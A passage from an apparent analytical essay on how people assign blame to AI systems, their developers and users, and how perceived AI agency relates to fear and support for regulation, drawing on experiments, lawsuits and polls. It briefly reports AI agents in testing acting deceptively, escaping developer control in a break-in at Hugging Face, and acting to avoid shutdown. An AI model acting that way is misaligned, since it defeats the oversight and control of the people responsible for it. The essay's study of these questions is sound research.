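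These differences could cost the victim a lot of money. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and each party pays only for its own share. The deployer would owe $55,000 under juror A's verdict, $47,000 under juror B's and $30,000 under juror C's. If the user has no money, the victim will get only the deployer's payment.

Nguyen and colleagues counted how often fault moved to the user or the victim, ignoring very small changes. They found such a shift in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), assuming the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share. Fault moved to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. The count fell to 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) when they assumed jurors should instead divide the AI's share in proportion to the other parties' shares, and counted only fault beyond that proportion. This second count excludes two verdicts that had given the AI all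 the fault, because there were no other shares from which to calculate proportions.

Which figure matters depends on what an AI system resembles. An employer generally has to answer for an employee's share of the fault, and a manufacturer often has to answer for its product. Both comparisons favour holding the company responsible, even though an employee is a full agent and a product is a thing. The proportional method treats the AI more like a bankrupt defendant, whose unpaid share American courts usually divide among the other parties according to their fault. Seeing the system as a tool doesn't settle who is responsible, because we blame the maker for a defective tool but the user for misusing one.

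The 27% is the better evidence that removing the AI makes people judge users and victims more harshly, because juror B's verdict didn't change the balance between the three human parties. But no comparison group judged the cases twice with the AI still on the list, so some jurors may have changed their verdicts because they had thought about the case again. Telling people that the law can't blame an AI system is also different from making them see less agency in it.

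### Less blame for a more capable robot

A system that seems to have more agency can also get less blame. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), Kawai, Miyake and colleagues had 48 people in Japan play a game for money against a robot, a computer and a woman they believed to be another participant. In each of ten rounds, each player either asked for more or gave way. If only one asked, that player earned 100 yen and the other earned 20. If both asked, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither earned anything.

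The researchers falsely told participants that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average. Each opponent asked for more six times and gave way four times, in random order. A participant who asked for more every time would have earned 4 × 100 − 6 × 10 = 340 yen. All participants earned less than 500 yen, and it was unclear whose fault that was.

Participants then rated how much they and their opponent had each caused the disappointing result and how responsible each was for it. The more agency they saw in the robot after the game, the less they considered it the cause (r = −0.40) or held it responsible (r = −0.43), compared with themselves. The correlations for the computer and the woman were in the same direction but weaker and not statistically significant.

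This seems to contradict the survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, in which respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment. But respondents were told that the characters had caused a death, while players in the game had to work out who had caused their loss. Kawai and colleagues suggest that people who thought the robot was capable looked for the mistake in their own play.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a player and a robot lose a game, and the player thinks one of them made a mistake that caused the loss. If the player expects a simple robot to make mistakes as often as they do, there is a 50% chance that it was at fault. If they expect a sophisticated robot to make only a quarter as many, the chance is 20%. Suppose the player would give the simple robot 60 points of blame for a mistake it had certainly made, and the sophisticated one 90. On average, the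 simple robot gets 0.5 × 60 = 30 points and the sophisticated one gets 0.2 × 90 = 18. Agency makes a robot more blameworthy if it caused the loss, but it also makes the player less likely to suspect the robot.

The agency measure in this study mostly reflected competence, with planning, thought and memory contributing most. That could help explain a conflict between studies that Stedtler and Leventi point out. In an experiment by Furlough and colleagues, people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as a human, but blamed a non-autonomous one only about as much as environmental factors. People who are told that a robot is autonomous learn that it made the decision, but if they are told that it is clever, they may think somebody else made the mistake.

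Participants rated the robot's agency after they had lost the game, so the correlations could also arise because those who blamed the robot then rated its abilities lower. Little money was at stake, and Kawai and colleagues note that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves, so people elsewhere might blame the robot more.

If their explanation is right, good work could protect an AI system from blame even if nobody sees it as a mere tool. If a chatbot has given people a hundred excellent answers and the next one causes trouble, they may assume they asked the wrong question. To test this, researchers would have to vary the quality of a system's earlier work and then show every participant the same ambiguous failure.

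### Blaming the nearest user

Both ways of seeing AI can lead people to blame the wrong party. If the system is only a tool, the obvious person to blame is whoever was using it. In Madeleine Elish's account, the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

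Users sometimes deserve blame, as Henry Brown did when he ordered the AI to rob a bank. It is more worrying that participants still gave him a rating of about 50 when he had only asked for money and the AI had decided to commit a crime. Some may have thought he should have supervised the AI or asked more carefully. But most people can't inspect how an AI system chooses its methods, while its developer can at least test it before release.

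The credit–blame asymmetry already works against users, and they may add to the problem by claiming full control when things go well. The creative professionals who told Anthropic's interviewer that they made all the decisions would find it hard to say, after a harmful mistake, that the system had made one of those decisions.

### Letting the company point at its system

People who see the system as an agent may instead blame the system and ask less of the company. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw more mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. A company could encourage this through how it describes its products.

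Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether such wording affects who people hold responsible. They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the instrument version the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The agent version also mentioned what the system "knew" about its users, where the instrument version referred to the company's data.

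Students rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients from 1 to 100. The averages hardly differed:

| | Agent wording | Instrument wording |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI system | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor argue that averages summarize the ratings poorly because many students answered exactly 0, 50 or 100. They used regression models that included each student's experience with AI. In these models, agent wording increased the responsibility that students with little experience assigned to the AI. They also report that it reduced the responsibility that all students assigned to the company, with a larger reduction among more experienced students.

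The result for the company is doubtful. The estimated effect of the wording and the estimated change in that effect with experience have opposite signs, which would normally mean that the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows, rather than strengthens. The company's average was also slightly higher under the agent wording. The study is therefore weak evidence that a company can escape responsibility by describing its system as an agent.

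In the same experiment, students with more AI experience held Dr. A.I. less responsible (r = −0.29), perhaps because they were less inclined to see it as humanlike. But experience had almost no correlation with how responsible they held the company (−0.03) or the patients (0.02), so people who hold a machine less responsible don't necessarily hold anyone else more responsible.

A company might still benefit in court from presenting its AI system as a separate party at fault. Petersen and Almor note that some companies have argued that they aren't legally responsible for what their AI systems tell people, and cite a case that Air Canada lost over its chatbot. The juror who gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data, and saw no reason to blame its deployer separately, might have been open to that argument. The participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments were less open to it when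 they knew what the developer had failed to do.

### Where California looks

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others not yet named as defendants. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) reports that he told a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

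Bonta doesn't describe the agents as simple tools, however. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models can find new weaknesses in computer networks, attack on their own and act deceptively to complete their tasks. He argues that OpenAI knew about these abilities and, during testing, removed safeguards that it builds into its public products. On this argument, a developer has to take more care with a system that is more capable of acting on its own.

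The state also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably", which can be consistent with calling the attack foreseeable. The keeper of a tiger can foresee that it may bite someone if it escapes, even without being able to predict whom. Carro and Lagnado offer a similar explanation for why their participants thought the developer could foresee the harm. People may have expected the company to anticipate some kind of damage, not that particular bank robbery.

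A court can rule on both of the state's legal grounds without deciding what the agents wanted. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, while the public nuisance claim concerns interference with rights that a community shares. For example, a court can judge whether OpenAI misled people about its safeguards by comparing its public statements with what it did. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

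California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the state had singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The spokesperson treated misbehaving models as a problem for the whole industry, but did not shift blame from the company to the agents.

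The case doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and a user, because OpenAI was testing its own agents and no outside user was involved. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, comes closer to that question. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the state's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state highlights the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a deadly shooting at Florida State University. So Florida is seeking to hold the developer responsible even where a human user allegedly did the harm. But attorneys general choose whom to sue, so the two lawsuits show where officials are looking for fault, but don't show how a court will divide it.

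Ordinary people's views matter more when an injured person sues and jurors have to assign percentages of fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose that victims should be able to collect all the compensation due to them from any deployer or user who was careless with generative AI. The European Union already has a similar rule for companies liable for the same damage from a defective product, including software. Such a rule would help a victim when jurors put too much fault on a user who can't pay, but not when they put it on the victim, as jurors like C did, because victims can't collect their own share from anyone.

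## Perceived risk and support for regulation

The last step of the claim is that people who come to see AI as a tool will fear it less, and that less fear will make them want less regulation. Experiments give some support to the idea that perceiving less agency in AI reduces fear, but the effect is small. Surveys show a strong connection between fear and support for regulation, but people also have many reasons for wanting regulation that don't depend on AI being an agent.

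None of this research varied output quality. The experiments changed how a text or video described a machine, and the surveys recorded opinions people already held.

### An assistant that sets its own goals

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans in total. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In the first experiment, 125 people read that Corion couldn't turn itself on or act independently. Another 129 read that it could do both, and that it had once turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and had decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations. Corion had the same job in both versions, so the versions differed in its independence, not in how well it worked.

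Participants rated Corion's agency on six capacities, including controlling itself and deciding its own goals. The average was 11.58 out of 100 for the dependent Corion and 74.74 for the independent one, a difference of 3.2 standard deviations. Participants also rated AI in general on statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". Those who had read about the independent Corion saw more harm in AI, but only by 0.28 standard deviations. Their support for bans on advanced AI was 0.12 standard deviations higher, which could easily be due to chance (p = .335).

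The second experiment varied whether Corion had feelings, and the last two varied feelings and autonomy separately. The table gives the effect of autonomy in standard deviations, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant. The figures for the last two experiments are converted from the reported test statistics, which give the size of the differences in support for bans but not their direction.

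| Experiment | Participants | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28* | 0.12 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24* | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11* | Less than 0.01 |

Autonomy raised perceived harm all three times, but by less each time. The average increase, weighted by sample size, is about 0.16. For bans, the same calculation gives at most 0.03, even if all three differences were in the same direction.

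Autonomy may have a small effect on support for bans that the four experiments missed, but a large effect is unlikely. In all four, people who thought AI more harmful also supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If a correlation of 0.5 reflected the effect of perceived harm on support, a rise of 0.16 in perceived harm would raise support for bans by only 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. An experiment needs about 2,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the largest of these had about 725.

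We can infer little about fear or support for bans from the meta-analysis by Pauketat and colleagues, which combines the four experiments. Its average effect of 0.70 for autonomy covers seven outcomes, including perceived autonomy itself and how much moral consideration AI deserves, and is raised by an effect of 3.2 on one of them.

The choice of bans may matter too. One statement was about "AI-enhanced humans" and another about sentient AI. Someone who dislikes an assistant that abandons its calculations has no particular reason to support either ban.

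The results for feelings were less consistent. In the second experiment, people who read that Corion had moods and emotions saw about 37 points more autonomy in it, although the text didn't mention autonomy. They also saw more harm in AI and supported bans more, each by about 0.3 standard deviations. But when the researchers described autonomy separately in the third experiment, feelings made no difference to perceived harm and slightly reduced support for bans. In the fourth, feelings affected neither. People in the second experiment may have been reacting to the autonomy they had assumed. If so, perceived autonomy can raise support for bans after all, but the evidence is weak because the effect appeared only once and then reversed.

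### What a ten-point fall would do

The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how much a fall in perceived agency would matter. A rise of about 63 points in perceived autonomy went with a rise of about 0.48 points in perceived harm, on a scale from 1 to 7. If the relationship were linear, a fall of 10 points would lower perceived harm by

0.48 × 10 ÷ 63 ≈ 0.08 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.48 runs from 0.06 to 0.90, so the fall could be as small as 0.01 or as large as 0.14. Ten points would be a big change in how people see a system, more than half the gap between the lowest-rated and highest-rated AI systems in the study by Ladak and colleagues.

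The experiment compared only two levels of autonomy, one very low and one high, so it can't show whether the relationship is linear, and it may well not be. Suppose people start to worry only when a system seems able to act against their wishes, at a rating of about 50. A fall from 40 to 30 would then have no effect on their worry, while a fall from 55 to 45 might remove most of the 0.48. The AI systems in the ratings by Ladak and colleagues were all below 40. If a threshold like this exists, excellent work could make those systems seem even less agentic without making anyone less afraid.

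Also, no group rated AI without reading about Corion, so we can't tell whether the independent Corion frightened people or the dependent one reassured them. The claim is about reassurance, and if the whole difference came from fright, describing AI as a tool would not reduce fear.

Some of the 0.48 may not be due to autonomy. People who read about the independent Corion also rated it about 30 points more capable of feeling, and either its apparent autonomy or its apparent capacity to feel could have made AI seem more harmful.

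When people see a system as a tool because they credit its output to its user, they conclude that the user is directing it, not that it is harmless. A person who credits a brilliant piece of hacking to the prompter may feel less afraid of the program and more afraid of whoever can buy it.

High-quality AI output could also reduce fear without affecting perceived agency. Malecki and colleagues found that people who liked AI art more tended to feel less threatened by AI, but liking it had almost no correlation with how much agency they saw. People may be less afraid of something that has given them pleasure.

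### Robots that can disobey

An earlier experiment with robots did find an effect on policy views. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They described the robots to one group as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to another as able only to follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity, and was more opposed to robotics research.

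The robots' ability to disregard commands may explain the difference. Corion also did something nobody had asked for, but reading about the wind is unlikely to seem threatening. The policy question in the robot study was also closer to what participants had just seen. People who had watched worrying robots could oppose research on robots, while people who had read about Corion could only support bans on other things. And fewer people would have had settled opinions in 2017, before ChatGPT, so a short video may have swayed them more easily.

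Złotowski and colleagues also found that feeling threatened statistically accounted for the opposition to research, and that the threat to jobs, resources and safety often accounted for more of it than the threat to human identity. But they varied only how they described the robots, not how threatened people felt, so opposition to robots could partly explain the feeling of threat instead of the other way round.

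If disobedience is what frightens people, a system that reliably does what it is asked could reassure them even if its work is mediocre.

### What predicts support for regulation

The evidence is much stronger for the second part of the last step, from fear to the demand for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 Americans answered between May and July 2023. Respondents gave their opinions on slowing AI down, through public campaigns or regulation, and on banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

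The researchers compared how well perceived risk and three kinds of trust predicted these opinions, adjusting each predictor for the others and for characteristics such as age and income. Each figure is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor. Asterisks mark statistically significant figures.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
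|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49* | 0.59* |
| Trust in government | 0.16* | 0.12* |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14* | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18* | −0.16* |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor. Demographics and exposure to AI explained 6–8% of the differences in opinion. Adding trust raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

This makes it possible to estimate how the ten-point fall would affect support for bans. A drop of 0.08 points in perceived harm is about 0.05 standard deviations on the AIMS risk scale, which has similar questions. Multiplying by 0.59 gives a drop of 0.03 standard deviations in support for bans, or about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The true effect may be smaller, because this estimate assumes that perceived risk causes all of the support associated with it. Some people may have disliked AI to begin with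 and therefore agreed both that it is dangerous and that governments should ban it.

The survey didn't measure perceived agency, and its risk questions don't show what people are afraid of. Three ask whether robots or AIs may be harmful (to the respondent personally, to people in the United States and to future generations), and one asks whether AI is likely to cause human extinction. Someone who expects terrorists to use AI to design a disease could agree with all four statements and still see AI as a mere tool.

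By itself, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI down (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and people with that trust tend to support these measures less. Trust in government predicts more support only among people whose trust in AI companies and AI is similar.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Most people in every country generally agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, as did those who knew more about AI. Trust in technology companies, trust in government, political ideology and occupation made no significant difference.

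The two studies therefore have conflicting results on trust, but they used different questions. A person who trusts OpenAI may agree that AI "requires regulation", the way banks and airlines do, and still see no reason to slow it down.

Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, placed either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI's consequences for society were unpredictable. This is different from the idea that machines seem to have minds when their behavior is unpredictable. People can be unsure how a technology will affect society without thinking it has a mind, as with the steam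 engine.

A German survey comes closer to asking about a system that acts on its own. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. An estimated 48% of those who strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable thought the EU's rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected that fear. But about 90% of all respondents wanted some legal requirements for AI, and the model implies similar shares among the most fearful (about 91%) and the least fearful (88%).

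Cremaschi and colleagues report that the fear of losing control explains 87.7% of the variance in opinions about the rules' strictness. That can't be true of individual opinions, because the percentages in their tables imply that the fear accounts for only about 9% of the variation in who answers "not strict enough". The fear seems to matter for how strict people want the rules to be, but much less than reported, and it makes almost no difference to whether they want rules at all.

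### Jobs, privacy and distrust

Many of the reasons people give for wanting regulation would be just as good if AI were a mere tool. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 Americans in June and July. Over the next ten years, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. A database can leak medical records and a machine can replace a worker without having goals of its own.

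People who used AI a lot were about as worried about privacy as people who didn't use it. Among those who had used it many times or almost every day in the past month, 69% expected it to have a negative effect on privacy, compared with 68% of those who hadn't used it. If daily use makes AI seem more like a tool, as some of the research on predictability suggests, it doesn't seem to remove this reason for wanting rules. Most heavy users also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, though the share was a little lower than among non-users (63% against 71%).

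The biggest change that the Annenberg Public Policy Center found was in opposition to new local data centres, which rose from 49% of people in February and March to 61% in June and July. This opposition is a demand for regulation of the AI industry, but it has little to do with what people think of a chatbot's mind.

Distrust of companies is another reason the last step may not hold. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) reports that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who give the developer all the credit for an impressive system may want more regulation because the system shows how much power a company they distrust has. Support for regulation could then rise as credit shifts to the developer, rather than fall.

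Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes a survey of 2,036 people by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Respondents' top priorities were child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards. For example, 90% thought it important to verify that AI products for children are safe before anyone uses them.

People can have several reasons for wanting AI regulated, which limits how much a fall in perceived agency could reduce that demand. Someone might worry about jobs, distrust AI companies, and fear both a loss of privacy and AI acting on its own. Seeing AI as a tool weakens only the last of these concerns, and the other three may be enough for that person to still want rules.

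### Whom or what the rules are for

A change in perceived agency may affect what people want regulated more than how much regulation they want, though surveys usually ask about the amount. Some rules apply to what users do, such as a law against cloning someone's voice to commit fraud. Others make companies liable for harm or require them to test their products. A third kind limits systems that act alone, for example by requiring a human to approve certain decisions.

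A person who sees AI as a tool has more reason to support rules for the people who use it and less reason to support limits on what it does by itself. Total support for regulation might not change. Suppose people rate their support for each kind of rule from 0 to 100, with the following invented averages.

| Kind of rule | People who see AI as an agent | People who see AI as a tool |
|---|---|---|
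| Penalties for users who misuse AI | 55 | 70 |
| Liability for companies | 60 | 65 |
| Limits on systems that act alone | 65 | 45 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

A poll that asked only whether AI needs more regulation would find no difference between the two groups. But the first group would elect politicians who restrict autonomous agents, and the second would elect ones who pursue fraudsters.

The experiments with Corion can't detect a change of this kind. Both bans named above and all three in the AIMS survey restrict the technology itself. Participants who came to see AI as less autonomous may have wanted tougher penalties for users, but the experiments included no question about that.

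There is some evidence that people fear users more than agents. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more worried about humans who use AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. In the same poll, 86% would require companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development. So people who fear misuse don't necessarily want to regulate only the misusers, perhaps because a few companies are easier to inspect than millions of users.

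Limits on systems that act alone are also popular. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 Americans in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patients are treated first. Around half thought it should play no part in these decisions. More people accepted it as an assistant, with 34% doing so for hiring and 26% for parole.

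People can want a human in charge precisely because they see AI as a tool, since they wouldn't leave a parole decision to a tool. They don't have to fear AI as an agent. Katherine Ognyanova, a researcher at Rutgers, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things". If a bank rejected loan applications with a formula that adds up points, applicants might object because they would have nobody to argue with.

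Survey questions about autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities in both parties supported an international treaty banning such weapons. Some supporters may imagine a weapon that turns on its owners, while others may think of landmines, which kill without a human decision and have no agency, and a question about the ban can't separate the two groups.

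### Polls before and after the break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave people an unusually clear example of AI agents doing something their developer didn't want. If perceived agency makes people want regulation, demand for it should have risen once the news spread.

Support for regulation was already high. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 74% of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The share of people who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little rose from 65% in the first survey to 68% in the second, but the difference could be due to chance. The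 second survey ended on 19 July, so it's of little use for measuring the effect of the news.

Polls from after the break-in also found strong support, but with different questions:

- MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.
- Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of Americans agreed with that description of its pace. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.
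- Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

The 74% who wanted a government agency and the 74% who had earlier said that the government wasn't doing enough were answering different questions, so the matching figures don't show that opinion stayed the same. A better comparison is Quinnipiac University Poll's question, asked in both March and September, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. But someone alarmed by the break-in could still expect AI to help with everyday tasks such as shopping.

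Focus groups give more direct evidence, though from few people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservatives and liberals, in late July and August. Participants reacted to arguments for AI safety rules as they listened. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which didn't persuade the conservatives. In the second, the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible to them.

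Participants' fear increased, but the policies already had support. In the first round, participants favoured all six proposals, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That fits the weak results for bans in the Corion experiments. The evidence is rough because the researchers were looking for a persuasive message and changed other parts of the script between rounds. For instance, the second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made people more willing to take it seriously.

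None of these poll questions measures perceived agency. How much people worry about autonomous agents depends on how likely and how bad they think the harm would be, as well as on what they think the agents can do. Two people may both say they aren't worried, one because he thinks AI can't plan anything and the other because he thinks it plans well and seems friendly. The wish for "human control" is just as ambiguous, since people might want to control an AI system that has its own aims or a company that is careless with its products.

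The closest poll questions predate the break-in. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports a poll from late May and early June in which three-quarters of Americans considered AI incapable of making ethical decisions. Gray, Gray and Wegner included morality among the capacities that make up agency. But respondents could have meant either that AI doesn't make moral decisions at all or that it makes bad ones, which would credit it with more agency.

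The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, tested Americans' knowledge of AI, including what it can do. Just under half correctly said that AI can deceive people, and fewer correctly said that it can act to avoid being shut down. People who scored high on the whole test were more likely to consider the risks of advanced AI a good reason not to develop it. We would expect this if seeing AI as an agent makes people want more restrictions. But the score doesn't isolate beliefs about agency, and people who know these facts have probably read more about AI in general, including its other dangers.

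Pollsters could fill this gap cheaply with the planning and self-control questions that Ladak and colleagues used. They could ask the same people these questions before and after an incident, along with separate questions about rules for users, companies and autonomous systems. They could then see whether people who came to see more agency in AI also changed what they wanted governments to do. They would also need to ask about jobs and privacy, because a frightening news story can remind people of other reasons they dislike AI.
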